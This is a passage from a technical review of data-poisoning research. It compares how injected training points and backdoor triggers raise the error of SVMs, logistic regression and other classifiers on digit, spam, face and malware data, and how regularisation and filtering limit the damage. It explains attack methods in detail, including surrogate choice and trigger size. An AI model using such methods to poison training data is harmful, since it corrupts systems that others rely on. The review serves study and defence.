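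| Poisoned points per 100 clean | MNIST 1 and 7 | Spambase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% (0.5) | 11.2% (1.0) |
| 5 | 8.7% (3.4) | 16.0% (1.5) |
| 10 | 21.0% (14.6) | 17.4% (1.9) |
| 15 | 29.6% (16.4) | 18.5% (2.0) |
| 20 | 39.1% (16.0) | 19.5% (1.9) |

On Spambase, the first ten poisoned emails did more than half the damage that forty did. On the digits, the second batch of poison did more than twice as much damage as the first, and later batches also did more than the first. The spam attack added too little error, relative to the ratio of poisoned to clean points, to count as effective with any amount of poison, while the digit attack was clearly effective from 10% upwards.

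The averages for the digit data are quite uncertain. At the highest dose, the standard deviation over ten splits is 16 percentage points, so the average has a standard error of about five points. Paudice and colleagues suspect that part of this variation arises because they chose one penalty for the digit classifier and kept it fixed as they added more poison. The attack also did not account for any effect of the poison on that choice.

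Random label flips were almost as harmful as optimised points on Spambase. At the highest contamination rate, they raised the error to 18.0%, compared with 19.5% for the optimised attack. Every Spambase feature is either 0 or 1, so an optimised email can't be much more extreme than a genuine one. With images, the attacker has more freedom to construct unusual points.

That freedom also makes the malicious points easier to detect. Paudice and colleagues tested a filter that compares each training point with trusted examples of its class and removes those too far away. On Spambase, the filter cut the error to 11.6% under the optimised attack but only to 14.9% under random flips, so random flips did more damage once the filter was in place. On the digits, it cut the error under the optimised attack from 39.1% to 7.0%, which suggests that most of the damage came from images unlike any real digit.

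### The same dose on seven datasets

Suya and colleagues compared datasets at a fixed dose of 3 poisoned points per 100 clean ones. They attacked a linear SVM with the influence, KKT, min-max and model-targeted attacks. The attacks had to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, and each feature of Enron and Dogfish within the range found in the data. The learner did not filter its training data. The table shows the damage from the best attack on each dataset, along with two ratios that Suya and colleagues use to explain it.

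| Dataset | Clean error | Added error (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ constraint size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

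The same share of poisoned points did about 13 times as much damage on Enron as on 1s and 7s. Results for logistic regression were similar, with error rising by 1.8 percentage points on 1s and 7s and by 33.1 on Enron. The error before the attack, or clean error, was a poor guide to the damage. Adult had by far the highest clean error but was hard to poison. To create the filtered version of Enron, Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of emails closest to the clean boundary. This almost eliminated the clean error but left the data as vulnerable as before.

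The four attacks usually did similar damage to a given dataset, which suggests the differences come from the data rather than from one attack failing on digits. However, three of the attacks need a target model, and Suya and colleagues produced all the targets by flipping labels. If that procedure rarely finds the most harmful targets for digits, all three attacks will look weak there.

Several attacks on Enron did less damage at higher contamination rates, which means that the search failed to find the best poisoned points. Suya and colleagues prove that an optimal attack never does less damage when the attacker may add more points, provided that genuine examples are allowed as poison. Suppose the best attack uses one poisoned point per 100 clean ones and the attacker may add three. The attacker can choose the other two to match the mix of clean and malicious examples already in the poisoned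 training set. The proportions then stay the same, so the learner arrives at the same model.

The Dogfish result needs separate caution because the attackers tailored the poison to the test images. The poison harmed the classifier's performance on those images far more than on the clean training images.

| Poisoned points per 100 clean | Error on clean training images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|
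| 0 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 31.8% |

The earlier attacks on this dataset used 1,800 training images, and a ratio of 0.1% of that is about two images. Suya and colleagues combined training and test errors to allow for the tailoring, which gave the 7.9 points in the main comparison. Neither figure directly measures the error on new images.

### Separation, spread and reach

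The explanation that Suya and colleagues propose uses the scores that the clean model gives to inputs. They define three quantities:

- The separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- The spread is the typical variation within a class. It is the square root of the two classes' variances, averaged in proportion to their size.
- The projected constraint size is the distance between the highest and lowest scores that any permitted poisoning point could have.

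All three grow in proportion to the weights, so only ratios between them are comparable across datasets. The permitted range is about four times as wide as the gap between the classes for 1s and 7s, and about a hundred times as wide for Enron, where attackers can place a point much further out than the clean emails.

To see why these quantities matter, Suya and colleagues solved a simplified problem exactly. Each input is a single number, and the two classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, $\sigma$. The poison must lie between $-u$ and $u$. The learner uses the hinge loss but can only choose the constant $b$ and whether the weight is $1$ or $-1$. They proved that the attacker needs only two kinds of points, $-u$ labelled positive and $u$ labelled negative. The best attack either shifts the boundary or reverses the classifier, depending on how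 large $u$ is.

Take $\sigma=1$, classes centred at −3 and 3, and a ratio of 3%. The average hinge loss on the clean data is 0.008 with the correct weight and 4.0 with the reversed weight. A poisoned point at distance $u$ adds a loss of $1+u$ under the correct weight when the boundary is in the middle, and nothing under the reversed weight. Reversal becomes possible when the poison outweighs the difference:

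$$0.03\,(1+u)\ \ge\ 4.0-0.008 .$$

This requires $u$ to be at least 132. Moving the classes closer together makes reversal easier.

| Class centres | Clean error | Error after the best shift | Distance $u$ needed to reverse the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and 3 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 132 |
| −1 and 1 | 15.87% | 15.93% | 53 |

In both cases, shifting the boundary has almost no effect, while reversal makes most of the answers wrong. The damage is all or nothing because the size of the weight is fixed. In experiments on 10,000 synthetic training points, Suya and colleagues let the weight take any value, and the damage grew gradually with $u$ once $u$ was large enough. Extreme poison makes the learner shrink the weight to reduce its loss on those points. The scores of the two clean classes then move closer together, so a small shift of the boundary misclassifies many more clean points.

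The normal distributions are a rough approximation at best. If Enron's scores followed them, a separation of 1.18 times the spread would give an error of about 28%, but the actual clean error is 2.9%. A few emails with extreme word counts may account for most of the spread. The Adult figure also depends on which test points are used. Suya and colleagues calculated the separation-to-spread ratios only from points that the clean model classifies correctly, since only those can become new errors. Using all the test points lowers Adult's ratio from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's, even though Adult is hard to poison.

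### A ceiling on the error

For data of any shape, Suya and colleagues derive an upper limit on the damage from an argument behind the min-max attack. Let $w'$ be the poisoned model and $w$ any other model, such as the one trained on clean data. (Both include the constant term.) Write $L$ for the average loss on the clean data and $P$ for the average loss on the poison. Then

$$\text{error}(w')\ \le\ L(w')\ \le\ L(w')+\varepsilon P(w')\ \le\ L(w)+\varepsilon P(w).$$

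The first step holds because every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, and the second because losses are never negative. The last step holds because $w'$ was trained to minimise this total, so no other model has a lower one. The attacker controls $P(w)$, but it can't exceed the largest loss of $w$ on any permitted point. The error of the poisoned model is therefore at most the clean loss of $w$ plus the poisoning ratio times that largest loss.

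Suppose the clean model has an average loss of 0.05 and gives permitted points scores between −4 and 4. The worst hinge loss is 5, so the error at a ratio of 3% can't exceed $0.05+0.03\times5$, or 20%. If the scores could range from −30 to 30, the worst loss would be 31.

| Range of permitted scores | Worst loss | Limit at 3% | Limit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to 4 | 5 | 20% | 55% |
| −30 to 30 | 31 | 98% | none |

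Suya and colleagues' theorem replaces the worst loss with a simpler expression based on the projected constraint size. The hinge loss can't exceed 1 plus that size, which is 9 in the first example and gives a looser limit of 32%. These calculations leave out regularisation, which adds a term for the size of the reference model's weights.

The argument works for any reference model, so the lowest limit comes from the model that minimises the right-hand side. Suya and colleagues searched for that model at a ratio of 3% and obtained limits of 20.1% for 1s and 7s and 34.9% for Dogfish. The best attacks had reached errors of only 3.6% and 8.7%. The limits apply to the error on the training data, and extending them to new data assumes that the two errors are similar. The limits leave open whether 1s and 7s resist poisoning at 3% or whether a better attack exists. Suya and colleagues suspect that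 the limits are much too high, because the hinge loss can count one badly misclassified example as several errors.

### Changing one dataset at a time

A correlation across seven datasets doesn't establish its cause, so Suya and colleagues also modified the experiment on 1s and 7s. In one test they kept the clean images and the 3% poisoning rate but let the poison use pixel values above 1, which are invalid in a real image.

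| Highest permitted pixel value | Separation ÷ constraint size | Added error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 |

This is good evidence that the damage depends on how far the poisoned points can be from the clean data, since nothing else changed. It may also explain why gradient cancelling lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 24 points on the same two digits with the same share of poisoned points, if its poisoned images were allowed to have pixel values outside the valid range.

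To vary the separation, Suya and colleagues took the 3% of correctly classified digits nearest the boundary and replaced digits far from it with copies of them. One set of copies raised the added error from 2.4 to 4.4 points, and ten sets raised it to 8.1. But they changed the test images in the same way. If most of the new errors fall on digits near the boundary, duplicating those digits in the test set would by itself nearly double the added error. The ratio of separation to constraint size also fell, from 0.23 to 0.12, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of separation.

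Filtering has the opposite effect because it shrinks the region in which poison can survive. Suya and colleagues combined two filters, one that removes points far from the centre of their class and one that measures that distance only along the line between the two class centres. On 1s and 7s at a ratio of 10%, the filters cut the added error from 7.7 points to 1.0, but raised the clean error from 1.2% to 2.4%. On Enron at 3%, they reduced the constraint size about elevenfold relative to the separation, but the added error fell only from 31.9 points to 25.6. Filtered Enron had a better ratio of separation to constraint size than unfiltered Dogfish, yet it suffered far more damage. The filters left Enron's classes overlapping as much as before, relative to their spread.

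Better features can increase the separation between classes. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from neural networks already trained on clean images. The attacker could poison only the linear classifier's training data, and each feature of the poison had to stay within the range of the clean data. Deeper and longer-trained networks gave greater separation relative to both spread and constraint size, and poisoning did less damage. The added error had a correlation of −0.98 with each ratio, though across only six networks. Those networks had been trained on labelled trucks and ships. When Suya and colleagues removed both classes from that earlier training, the correlation weakened to −0.66 for the ratio to spread and −0.90 for the ratio to constraint size.

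The ratios are less useful for comparing different kinds of learner. At a ratio of 3%, gradient cancelling reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10 with the large network ResNet-18 than on MNIST with a small convolutional network, although by both measures CIFAR-10 should have been harder to poison.

Limits on what a poisoned email can contain may help explain why spam was the harder dataset to damage for Paudice and colleagues, who used Spambase, and the easiest for Suya and colleagues, who used Enron. A poisoned Spambase email can only include or omit each of 54 words, whereas a poisoned Enron email can repeat a word as many times as any email in the dataset does. The two studies also used different learners, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of these limits.

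### Why one point in 100 can do more than 3% of a full dataset

The digit experiments disagree less when averages replace selected runs, but a substantial gap remains. With 100 training images, it usually took 4–6% poisoned points, not 1%, to reach an error of 15–20%. The table compares the averaged SVM results of Biggio and colleagues with those of Paudice and colleagues, who used 800 images, and Suya and colleagues, who used the full set. MNIST contains about 13,000 training images of 1s and 7s.

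| Clean training images | Loss | Poisoned points per 100 clean | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (three digit pairs) | Hinge | 4–6 | 15–20% |
| 800 | Squared | 5 | 8.7% |
| 800 | Squared | 10 | 21.0% |
| About 13,000 | Hinge | 3 | 3.6% |
| About 13,000 | Hinge | 10 | 8.9% |

The errors fall as the training set grows, possibly because more images constrain the classifier in more directions. With 100 images of 784 pixels each, there are at least 684 directions in which only the penalty limits the poison's effect, and new digits will often differ from the training images along some of them. With thousands of images, there are far fewer such directions. Errors on Spambase were also lower with more training data. At a contamination rate of about 15%, linear classifiers reached errors of up to 30% with 100 training emails and 18.5% with 200. However, the training methods differed, and Paudice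 and colleagues had removed duplicate emails.

The penalty changed along with the training set size. Biggio and colleagues used $C=1$ with 100 images, which corresponds to $\lambda=0.01$, while Suya and colleagues used $\lambda=0.09$. For an SVM without a constant term, the limit on how far poison can move the weights is proportional to $\varepsilon/\lambda$. This ratio is 1 for a single poisoned point among 100 under the weaker penalty and 0.33 for a 3% dose under the stronger one, so the limit was a third as large despite three times the dose. However, Suya and colleagues say that their conclusions are insensitive to the choice of $\lambda$, which is evidence against the penalty being the whole explanation, at least for large training sets.

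Differences in the constraint set are a less likely cause. Biggio and colleagues also used pixel values between 0 and 1 and limited how far a point could move. In the test with invalid pixels, the poison needed a range ten times as wide to add 15.6 points on the full dataset. The strength of the attack probably isn't the cause either, because the simple gradient search of 2012 did more damage with less poison than the best of the four newer methods Suya and colleagues used. The squared loss may explain some of the damage at 800 images, because it gives extreme points more influence.

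One experiment could separate these causes by training the same SVM on 100, 800 and 13,000 images of 1s and 7s, using several values of $\lambda$ and the same ratios of poison at each size. It would fix $\lambda$ rather than $C$, because holding $C$ at 1 would let $\lambda$ fall from 0.01 with 100 images to less than 0.0001 with 13,000. Each combination would need dozens of random training sets, with every run reported, because the damage varies widely in small samples. The attacker would use separate validation images and keep all pixels in range, and random label flips would provide a baseline. If the damage still fell as the training set grew, with $\lambda$ and the ratio fixed, the amount of clean data would be protecting the classifier. If the three sizes gave similar results, the penalty would be the better explanation. Repeating the test with the squared loss and with a wider pixel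 range would show how much those two choices add to the damage.

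## Experiments comparing simple and complex models on digits and faces

The digit experiments could disagree because they used different numbers of clean images or penalties of different strengths. Demontis and colleagues varied only the penalty, training a simple and a complex version of each learner with the same share of poisoned training points. The simple version nearly always had a lower error, but its advantage ranged from zero to more than twenty percentage points.

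### Why weak regularisation should help the attacker

The argument concerns a single poisoning point. If the attacker changes its pixels by a small step $\delta$, the loss on held-out clean data rises by about $\delta\cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the point's pixels. A step of length $d$ does the most harm when it follows $g$, and it then raises the loss by

$$d\,\lVert g\rVert .$$

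Demontis and colleagues call the length of $g$ the size of the input gradients. An attacker who doesn't know the real model has to follow the gradient $\hat g$ of a surrogate instead. The loss of the real model then rises by

$$d\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $\hat g$. The cosine is the gradient alignment. If $g$ has length 10 and the step has length 0.5, a white-box attacker raises the loss by 5, and an attacker whose surrogate has an alignment of 0.4 raises it by 2.

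Another measure, the variability of the loss landscape, shows how much the surrogate depends on its training sample. The attacker retrains the surrogate on new samples and computes the variance of the loss at a fixed attack point. If the variance is high, a maximum of the surrogate's loss may not be a maximum of the real model's loss.

Regularisation affects the length of $g$. For an SVM, $g$ is proportional to the poisoning point's coefficient, which cannot exceed $C$. A larger $C$ therefore allows a longer gradient, although the trained coefficient may be far below this limit.

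This argument suggests, but does not prove, that poisoning damages complex models more. The approximation holds for small steps, or for larger ones if the loss curves only gently. It includes the harm from changing the pixels but not the harm already done by flipping the label. It also estimates the loss, which can rise a lot without changing any of the model's answers, so testing the argument requires measuring error rates.

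### White-box attacks on the four learners

Each repetition used 500 digit images for training, 1,000 to guide the attack, and another 1,000 to measure the error. The attacker raised the contamination rate in steps to 20%, and all results below are averages over ten random splits.

The face experiments used the same settings as the digit experiments, except for the simple logistic model ($C=0.1$), the complex ridge model ($\alpha=1$) and the RBF SVMs, which had a wider kernel ($\gamma=0.001$) and $C$ values of 10 and 1,000.

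Without poison, the two versions of each learner were about equally accurate. All eight models misclassified 3–5% of the digits and 13–17% of the faces. The largest difference was on faces, where the simple linear SVM misclassified 17% and the complex one 14%. The table gives the test error under white-box attack, with the complex version first.

| Learner | Digits, 5% poison | Digits, 20% | Faces, 5% | Faces, 20% |
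|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 30% / 6% | 34% / 9% | 27% / 19% | 44% / 30% |
| Logistic regression | 24% / 9% | 31% / 28% | 37% / 31% | 44% / 43% |
| Ridge classifier | 15% / 12% | 32% / 32% | 40% / 32% | 44% / 39% |
| RBF SVM | 21% / 5% | 37% / 14% | 34% / 18% | 46% / 28% |

On digits, most of the damage to the complex linear SVM occurred by 5% contamination, when its error was 30%. The error then rose only to 33% at 10% contamination and 34% at 20%. The simple logistic model had errors of 9%, 15% and 28% at the same three rates. Its error at 20% contamination was close to the complex logistic model's error of 27% at 10%, so strong regularisation mostly delayed the damage to logistic regression rather than preventing it. Under the white-box attack, the simple SVM remained more accurate than the complex one at every contamination rate tested.

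On faces at 20% contamination, all four complex models and the simple logistic model had error rates above 41%, the rate from always choosing the larger class. Differences between models this inaccurate have little practical meaning, so the results at 5% contamination are more informative.

The gap in error between the simple and complex versions of a model also reflects how much their regularisation differed. On digits, the strength of the penalty differed by a factor of 10,000 between the two linear SVMs, 1,000 between the two logistic models and 10 between the two ridge classifiers. At 5% contamination, the gaps in error were 24, 15 and 3 percentage points respectively. The small gap for ridge is therefore weak evidence that regularisation matters less for that learner, because the two ridge models may have been too similar.

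These results help explain why a few poisoned digits greatly increased the error in small experiments but hardly affected it in large ones. At 10% contamination, the simple linear SVM had an error of 7%, though it was trained on only 500 images. Suya and colleagues trained an SVM with a penalty of similar strength on about 13,000 images, and its error was 8.9% at slightly lower contamination. The two experiments used different digits, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a strong penalty can protect an SVM even when clean images are scarce.

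### What the significance tests cover

To test whether the differences could be due to chance, Demontis and colleagues counted the repetitions in which the complex version had the higher error. With ten repetitions, this two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.002 if the complex version did worse in all ten, 0.02 if it did worse in nine, and 0.11 if it did worse in eight.

| Learner | Digits, white-box, 5% | Faces, white-box, 5% | Digits, surrogates, 20% | Faces, surrogates, 20% |
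|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | below 0.01 | 0.10 | below 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Ridge classifier | 0.02 | 0.02 | below 0.01 | 0.75 |
| RBF SVM | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.11 |

The figures for white-box attacks all come from 5% contamination. At that level, the complex version of each of the four learners did significantly worse than the simple version on digits. The same was true on faces for every learner except logistic regression (p = 0.10). The figures for 20% contamination compare the harm done to other models by points computed on a simple surrogate with the harm done by points computed on a complex one.

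There is no such test for white-box attacks at 20% contamination, where the two ridge classifiers had the same error on digits and the two logistic models differed by three points. The test also does not account for the size of a difference, so a gap of one point in every repetition would be as significant as a gap of twenty. The face repetitions share too many images to count as independent.

### Poison that barely looks altered

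The poisoned digits are barely altered for complex SVMs but visibly distorted for simple ones, and the faces show the same difference. About 26 nearly genuine digits with wrong labels among 500 clean ones were enough to produce a 30% error in the complex linear SVM.

The experiments include no baseline of plain label flips, so it is unclear how much of that damage came from the optimisation. If the images hardly changed, much of the harm may have come from the false labels. The pattern also makes complex models harder to defend, because a filter for unusual images would detect little.

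### When the surrogate does more harm than the real model

The white-box attack was sometimes much weaker than attacks computed on surrogate models. Demontis and colleagues computed poisoning points on each of the eight models, trained on separate data, and tested all the points on every target. On digits at 20% contamination, the white-box attack raised the error of the simple linear SVM to only 9%, while points computed on a simple logistic model raised it to 26%.

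The white-box result therefore made this model look far more robust than it was. One likely reason is that the SVM's gradient is accurate only for tiny steps. The logistic loss is smooth everywhere, so a search on a logistic model can follow its gradient further.

Poisoning could also damage complex models more than the white-box attack did. On faces at 5% contamination, the white-box attack raised the error of the complex linear SVM to 27%, but poisoning points crafted against a complex ridge classifier raised it to 44%. It is fairer to compare models by the most damaging attack recorded for each, whether white-box or through a surrogate.

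| Learner (complex / simple) | Digits, 5% poison | Digits, 20% | Faces, 5% | Faces, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 30% / 7% | 41% / 26% | 44% / 23% | 47% / 41% |
| Logistic regression | 25% / 9% | 37% / 28% | 42% / 32% | 45% / 43% |
| Ridge classifier | 16% / 12% | 34% / 32% | 43% / 32% | 47% / 42% |
| RBF SVM | 21% / 5% | 42% / 14% | 35% / 20% | 46% / 39% |

The simple version has the lower error in all sixteen comparisons, so the main finding doesn't depend on one weak search. But when there is a lot of poison, simplicity protects less than in the white-box results. For the linear SVM on digits at 20%, the gap shrinks from 25 points to 15. On faces at 20%, the simple models reach 39–43% error, about as bad as always choosing the larger class. At 5% the gaps remain large, and for the linear SVM on faces the gap grows from 8 points to 21.

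The simple RBF SVM on digits stands out with an error of only 14% at the highest share of poisoning points. The surrogates provide the weakest check on this result, because points crafted against other types of learner hardly affected the model. The figure therefore rests on the white-box attack and one RBF surrogate with the same settings.

### Choosing a surrogate

An attacker who alters inputs after training generally does best with a simple surrogate. For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues conclude that the best surrogate has about the same complexity as the target. On digits at 5% contamination, poisoning points crafted on a complex linear SVM raised the error of another complex linear SVM from 4% to 30% but left the error of a simple one unchanged. At 20%, points crafted on a complex RBF SVM raised the error of a complex RBF SVM to 42% and that of a simple one to only 4%.

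The rule has exceptions. With 20% contamination, simple logistic and ridge surrogates did more harm to the complex linear models than complex surrogates did. Their points raised the error of the complex linear SVM to 40% and 41%, against 29% for points from a surrogate with the SVM's own settings. The SVM surrogates whose loss varied more across training samples produced the more harmful points, so low variability was not the deciding factor either. On faces, a surrogate's complexity made no significant difference to how well it worked on average.

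Gradient alignment only loosely predicts the success of a surrogate. On both digits and faces, alignment had a correlation of 0.31 with the ratio of black-box to white-box error, so alignment accounts for about a tenth of the variation in that ratio. Some of the rest must come from the white-box search, because the ratio rises whenever the search on the real model ends in a poor maximum.

An attacker would still benefit from knowing how strongly the target is regularised. Demontis and colleagues recommend finding this out first and cite published methods for estimating a model's settings. A defender can't rely on keeping the regularisation strength secret, particularly for linear models, where the simple logistic and ridge surrogates worked against both the strongly and weakly regularised versions.

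### Random forests and neural networks

The experiments also targeted two kinds of very flexible model, random forests and neural networks. If complexity always made a model easier to poison, these should have been the easiest to poison. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. The neural networks had two hidden layers of 200 units each, with or without a penalty on the weights.

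On digits, the forests' error was 5% on clean data and never exceeded 6%, whichever surrogate the attacker used. Points crafted with simple logistic and ridge models also barely affected the neural networks, but points crafted with a complex linear SVM raised the unpenalised network's error from 4% to 12%. Demontis and colleagues suggest that forests and neural networks have enough capacity to fit a few strange examples without changing their predictions on other inputs.

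The neural networks and forests resisted poisoning much less on faces than on digits, so their resistance on digits was partly due to the task. At 20% contamination, poisoning points crafted against a simple logistic model raised the error of both neural networks to 33%, about double their error on clean data. The forests' error rose from 21–22% to 30–31%.

The digit results also have another explanation. The attacker never computed poisoning points on a forest or a neural network, because forests have no gradient to follow and the training problem for networks is much harder to attack in this way. Both were poisoned only with points computed on other models, which can fail simply because they do not suit the target. This can make a model look more robust than it is. On digits at 20% contamination, points from a simple logistic model raised the error of the complex RBF SVM only from 3% to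 4%, while points from an RBF surrogate raised it to 42%.

The results for the two random forests also don't support the idea that extra capacity protects a model. One forest limited its trees to a depth of six and the other set no limit, yet both resisted poisoning equally well on digits. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) has since introduced an attack designed for decision trees and describes how to extend it to random forests. Running such an attack on the same digits would show whether the forests were robust or whether the original poison failed because it was designed for a different kind of model.

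Demontis and colleagues also state that nonlinear models are generally more robust than linear ones. In their white-box poisoning experiments, however, the complex RBF SVM, a nonlinear model, had the highest error of all eight models at 20% contamination on both datasets. The simple version of each learning algorithm was consistently safer than the complex version, but the results do not provide a reliable ranking across algorithms.

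### How far the design carries

The advantage of the simple models may shrink with larger training sets, but the experiment can't show whether it does, because the number of clean images never varied.

The experiment also tested only two settings per learner, so it can't show where the protection begins. Between $C=0.01$ and $C=100$, the damage might fall steadily or drop suddenly, and a setting chosen for accuracy on clean data could lie anywhere in that range. The settings also stayed fixed as the poison increased, whereas the penalty would normally be chosen from the data. Demontis and colleagues released their code in SecML, a Python library, so more settings could be tested without rebuilding the attacks.

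### Complexity and backdoors

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) tested many more settings in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, but for backdoor attacks. They trained two-class models on 1,500 images of digits, objects from CIFAR-10, or photographs from Imagenette, which has ten easily recognised classes. They tried ten penalties for each learner and, for the RBF SVM, combined each penalty with five kernel widths. On digits, the trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in a corner. Unless stated otherwise, 10% of the training images carried a trigger and a false label.

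To see how readily a model picks up the backdoor, they introduce the poisoned examples gradually. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}}(w)+\beta L_{\text{backdoor}}(w)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

and $\beta$ rises from 0, where the model ignores the poisoned examples, to 1, where it gives them full weight. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on new images with the trigger against $\beta$. A curve that falls steeply at the start belongs to a model that learns the backdoor quickly. The steepness at $\beta=0$ can be calculated from the clean model with the same inverse-Hessian formula that attackers use, so a designer can compare settings without retraining on poisoned data each time.

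Weaker regularisation, more poison and larger triggers all made the curves steeper. With strong enough regularisation, some models classified clean images accurately and largely ignored the trigger. Cinà and colleagues confirmed this for RBF SVMs by training them on poisoned data at every combination of settings.

A linear model shows why this is possible. Suppose the trigger changes $k$ pixels from 0 to 1 and has to raise the score by 2, from −1 to 1. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this adds $2/k$ to the weight of each of these pixels. If their weights were zero before, the squared length of the weights grows by $k(2/k)^2=4/k$, which is 0.44 for a patch of 3 by 3 pixels and 0.11 for one of 6 by 6. A strong penalty on the squared length can keep the model from learning the small patch while leaving the rest of the model intact, but it penalizes the larger patch only a quarter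 as much. This fits the finding that larger triggers left fewer settings that were both accurate and safe.

The measurements support this account. As linear classifiers learned the backdoor, their weights generally grew. Among the seven training images that most influenced the prediction for a test image, many contained the trigger when the model was complex, but not when it was simple.

Kernel width affected the curves in the same direction as the penalty. Reducing $\gamma$, which widens the kernel, made them flatter but also raised the loss on test data. The RBF models of Demontis and colleagues differed only in $C$, so these results are better evidence on width, but they concern backdoors rather than indiscriminate poisoning. A backdoor adds a rule that hardly conflicts with the clean images, whereas indiscriminate poison contradicts them directly. A kernel wide enough to be insensitive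 to a small patch could still let mislabelled digits shift the whole boundary.

According to one sentence in the paper, the safe settings for linear classifiers are weakly regularised. This is probably a mistake, because it contradicts the paper's curves and its advice to regularise as much as possible.

The steepness measure is less useful for neural networks. Cinà and colleagues trained two networks, the smaller ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on all ten Imagenette classes. In the table, attack success is the share of images containing the trigger that the network assigned to the attacker's class.

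| Network | Passes over the data | Attack success, 5% poison | Attack success, 15% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 42% | 88% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 53% | 89% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72% | 94% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 81% | 95% |

More training and a larger network both helped the attacker when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but made little difference at 15%. The estimated steepness, which ranges from −1 to 1, was above 0.99 in all eight cases when calculated close to $\beta=0$, so it was nearly the same for a backdoor that worked 42% of the time as for one that worked 95% of the time.

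### Newer evidence

Some later results conflict with the backdoor learning curves. Granziol and Flynn trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found that, at ordinary learning rates and with little poison, a weaker penalty on the weights made a backdoor less successful. This agrees with their theory for linear regression on random data. But the two studies used very different models and amounts of poison, so the conflict may mean only that the effect of the penalty depends on the model and the amount of poison.

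The same experiments show that the learning rate can matter more than one would expect from the penalty. With 0.1% of the images poisoned, lowering the learning rate from 0.03 to 0.01 cut the backdoor's success rate from 77% to 2%, and accuracy fell from 89% to 85%. With 1% poisoned, the lower learning rate hardly helped, and the backdoor still worked 90% of the time.

The penalty on input gradients that Granziol tested on deep networks is closer to the gradient argument. It also weakened a backdoor whose trigger slightly warps the whole image. But these gradients measure the effect of changing an image shown to the trained model, while the poisoning argument is about changing a training image. The result is therefore encouraging for the general idea but does not confirm it for indiscriminate poisoning.

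*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) computes guarantees against label flips for groups of models that vote, so its evidence does not depend on any particular attack. On MNIST, kernel regression models with a weak penalty ($\lambda=0.0001$) were not robust individually, and taking their inner workings into account did little to improve on a guarantee that assumes the worst about each model. With a penalty a thousand times stronger, the pattern changed. This supports the view that regularisation protects kernel models, though only against flipped labels and, again, with just two settings.

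## Experiments that adjust regularisation to the attack

Developers usually use their data to choose the strength of regularisation, and they can choose it again if the data is poisoned. Most attack experiments leave out this second choice. Including it considerably changes how useful regularisation appears, provided the developer has some data that the attacker could not alter.

### Three penalties on a malware detector

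Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) obtained some of the most pessimistic results with a malware detector. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, they trained linear classifiers to separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones using counts of 114 keywords in each file's structure. They used the squared loss with an L1 penalty (the Lasso), an L2 penalty (ridge) or an equal mix of the two (the elastic net). Each training set had 300 files and each test set had 5,000, and they averaged the results over five random draws.

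The attacker added up to 75 files, or 20% of the final training set. With all 75 added, the error of the Lasso rose from 2% to 20%, and the other two did only slightly better. Random label flips did far less damage. Files computed on a separate sample of 300 did about as much harm as files computed on the real training set, so the attacker did not need access to the victim's data.

A malware detector that is wrong a fifth of the time is useless. But the attacker also added many poisoned files, 25 for every 100 clean ones. This raised the error rate by 18 percentage points, which falls short of the threshold Suya and colleagues set for an effective attack.

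Much smaller doses changed which keywords the models relied on. Xiao and colleagues ranked the features by the size of their weights and compared the top $k$ before and after the attack. If the two lists share $r$ of $d$ features, the consistency index is

$$\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)},$$

which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for the overlap expected by chance. With 114 keywords and lists of 30, chance alone gives about 8 shared keywords, and 15 shared keywords give an index of 0.32. For the Lasso, the index fell almost to zero with less than 5% contamination, or fewer than 16 files. Ridge held up better.

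Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge spreads its weight over many features, so each training point has less influence on the ranking. They also point out that the L1 penalty is known for robustness because it copes well with random noise, whereas poison pushes the model consistently in one direction.

### Letting the defender choose again

Xiao and colleagues searched for the best regularisation penalty for each method, but their attack then treats that penalty as fixed. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) argue in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* that this exaggerates the danger, because a defender who notices rising errors would regularise more. The defender needs a trusted validation set, a small collection of examples known to be clean, to notice those errors. A company might have one because it can vouch for a few of its data sources.

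Their formulation adds the defender's choice to the attacker's two-level problem:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{X_p}\; V\big(w^*\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*=\arg\min_{w}\Big[L(w,X_p)+\frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2\Big].$$

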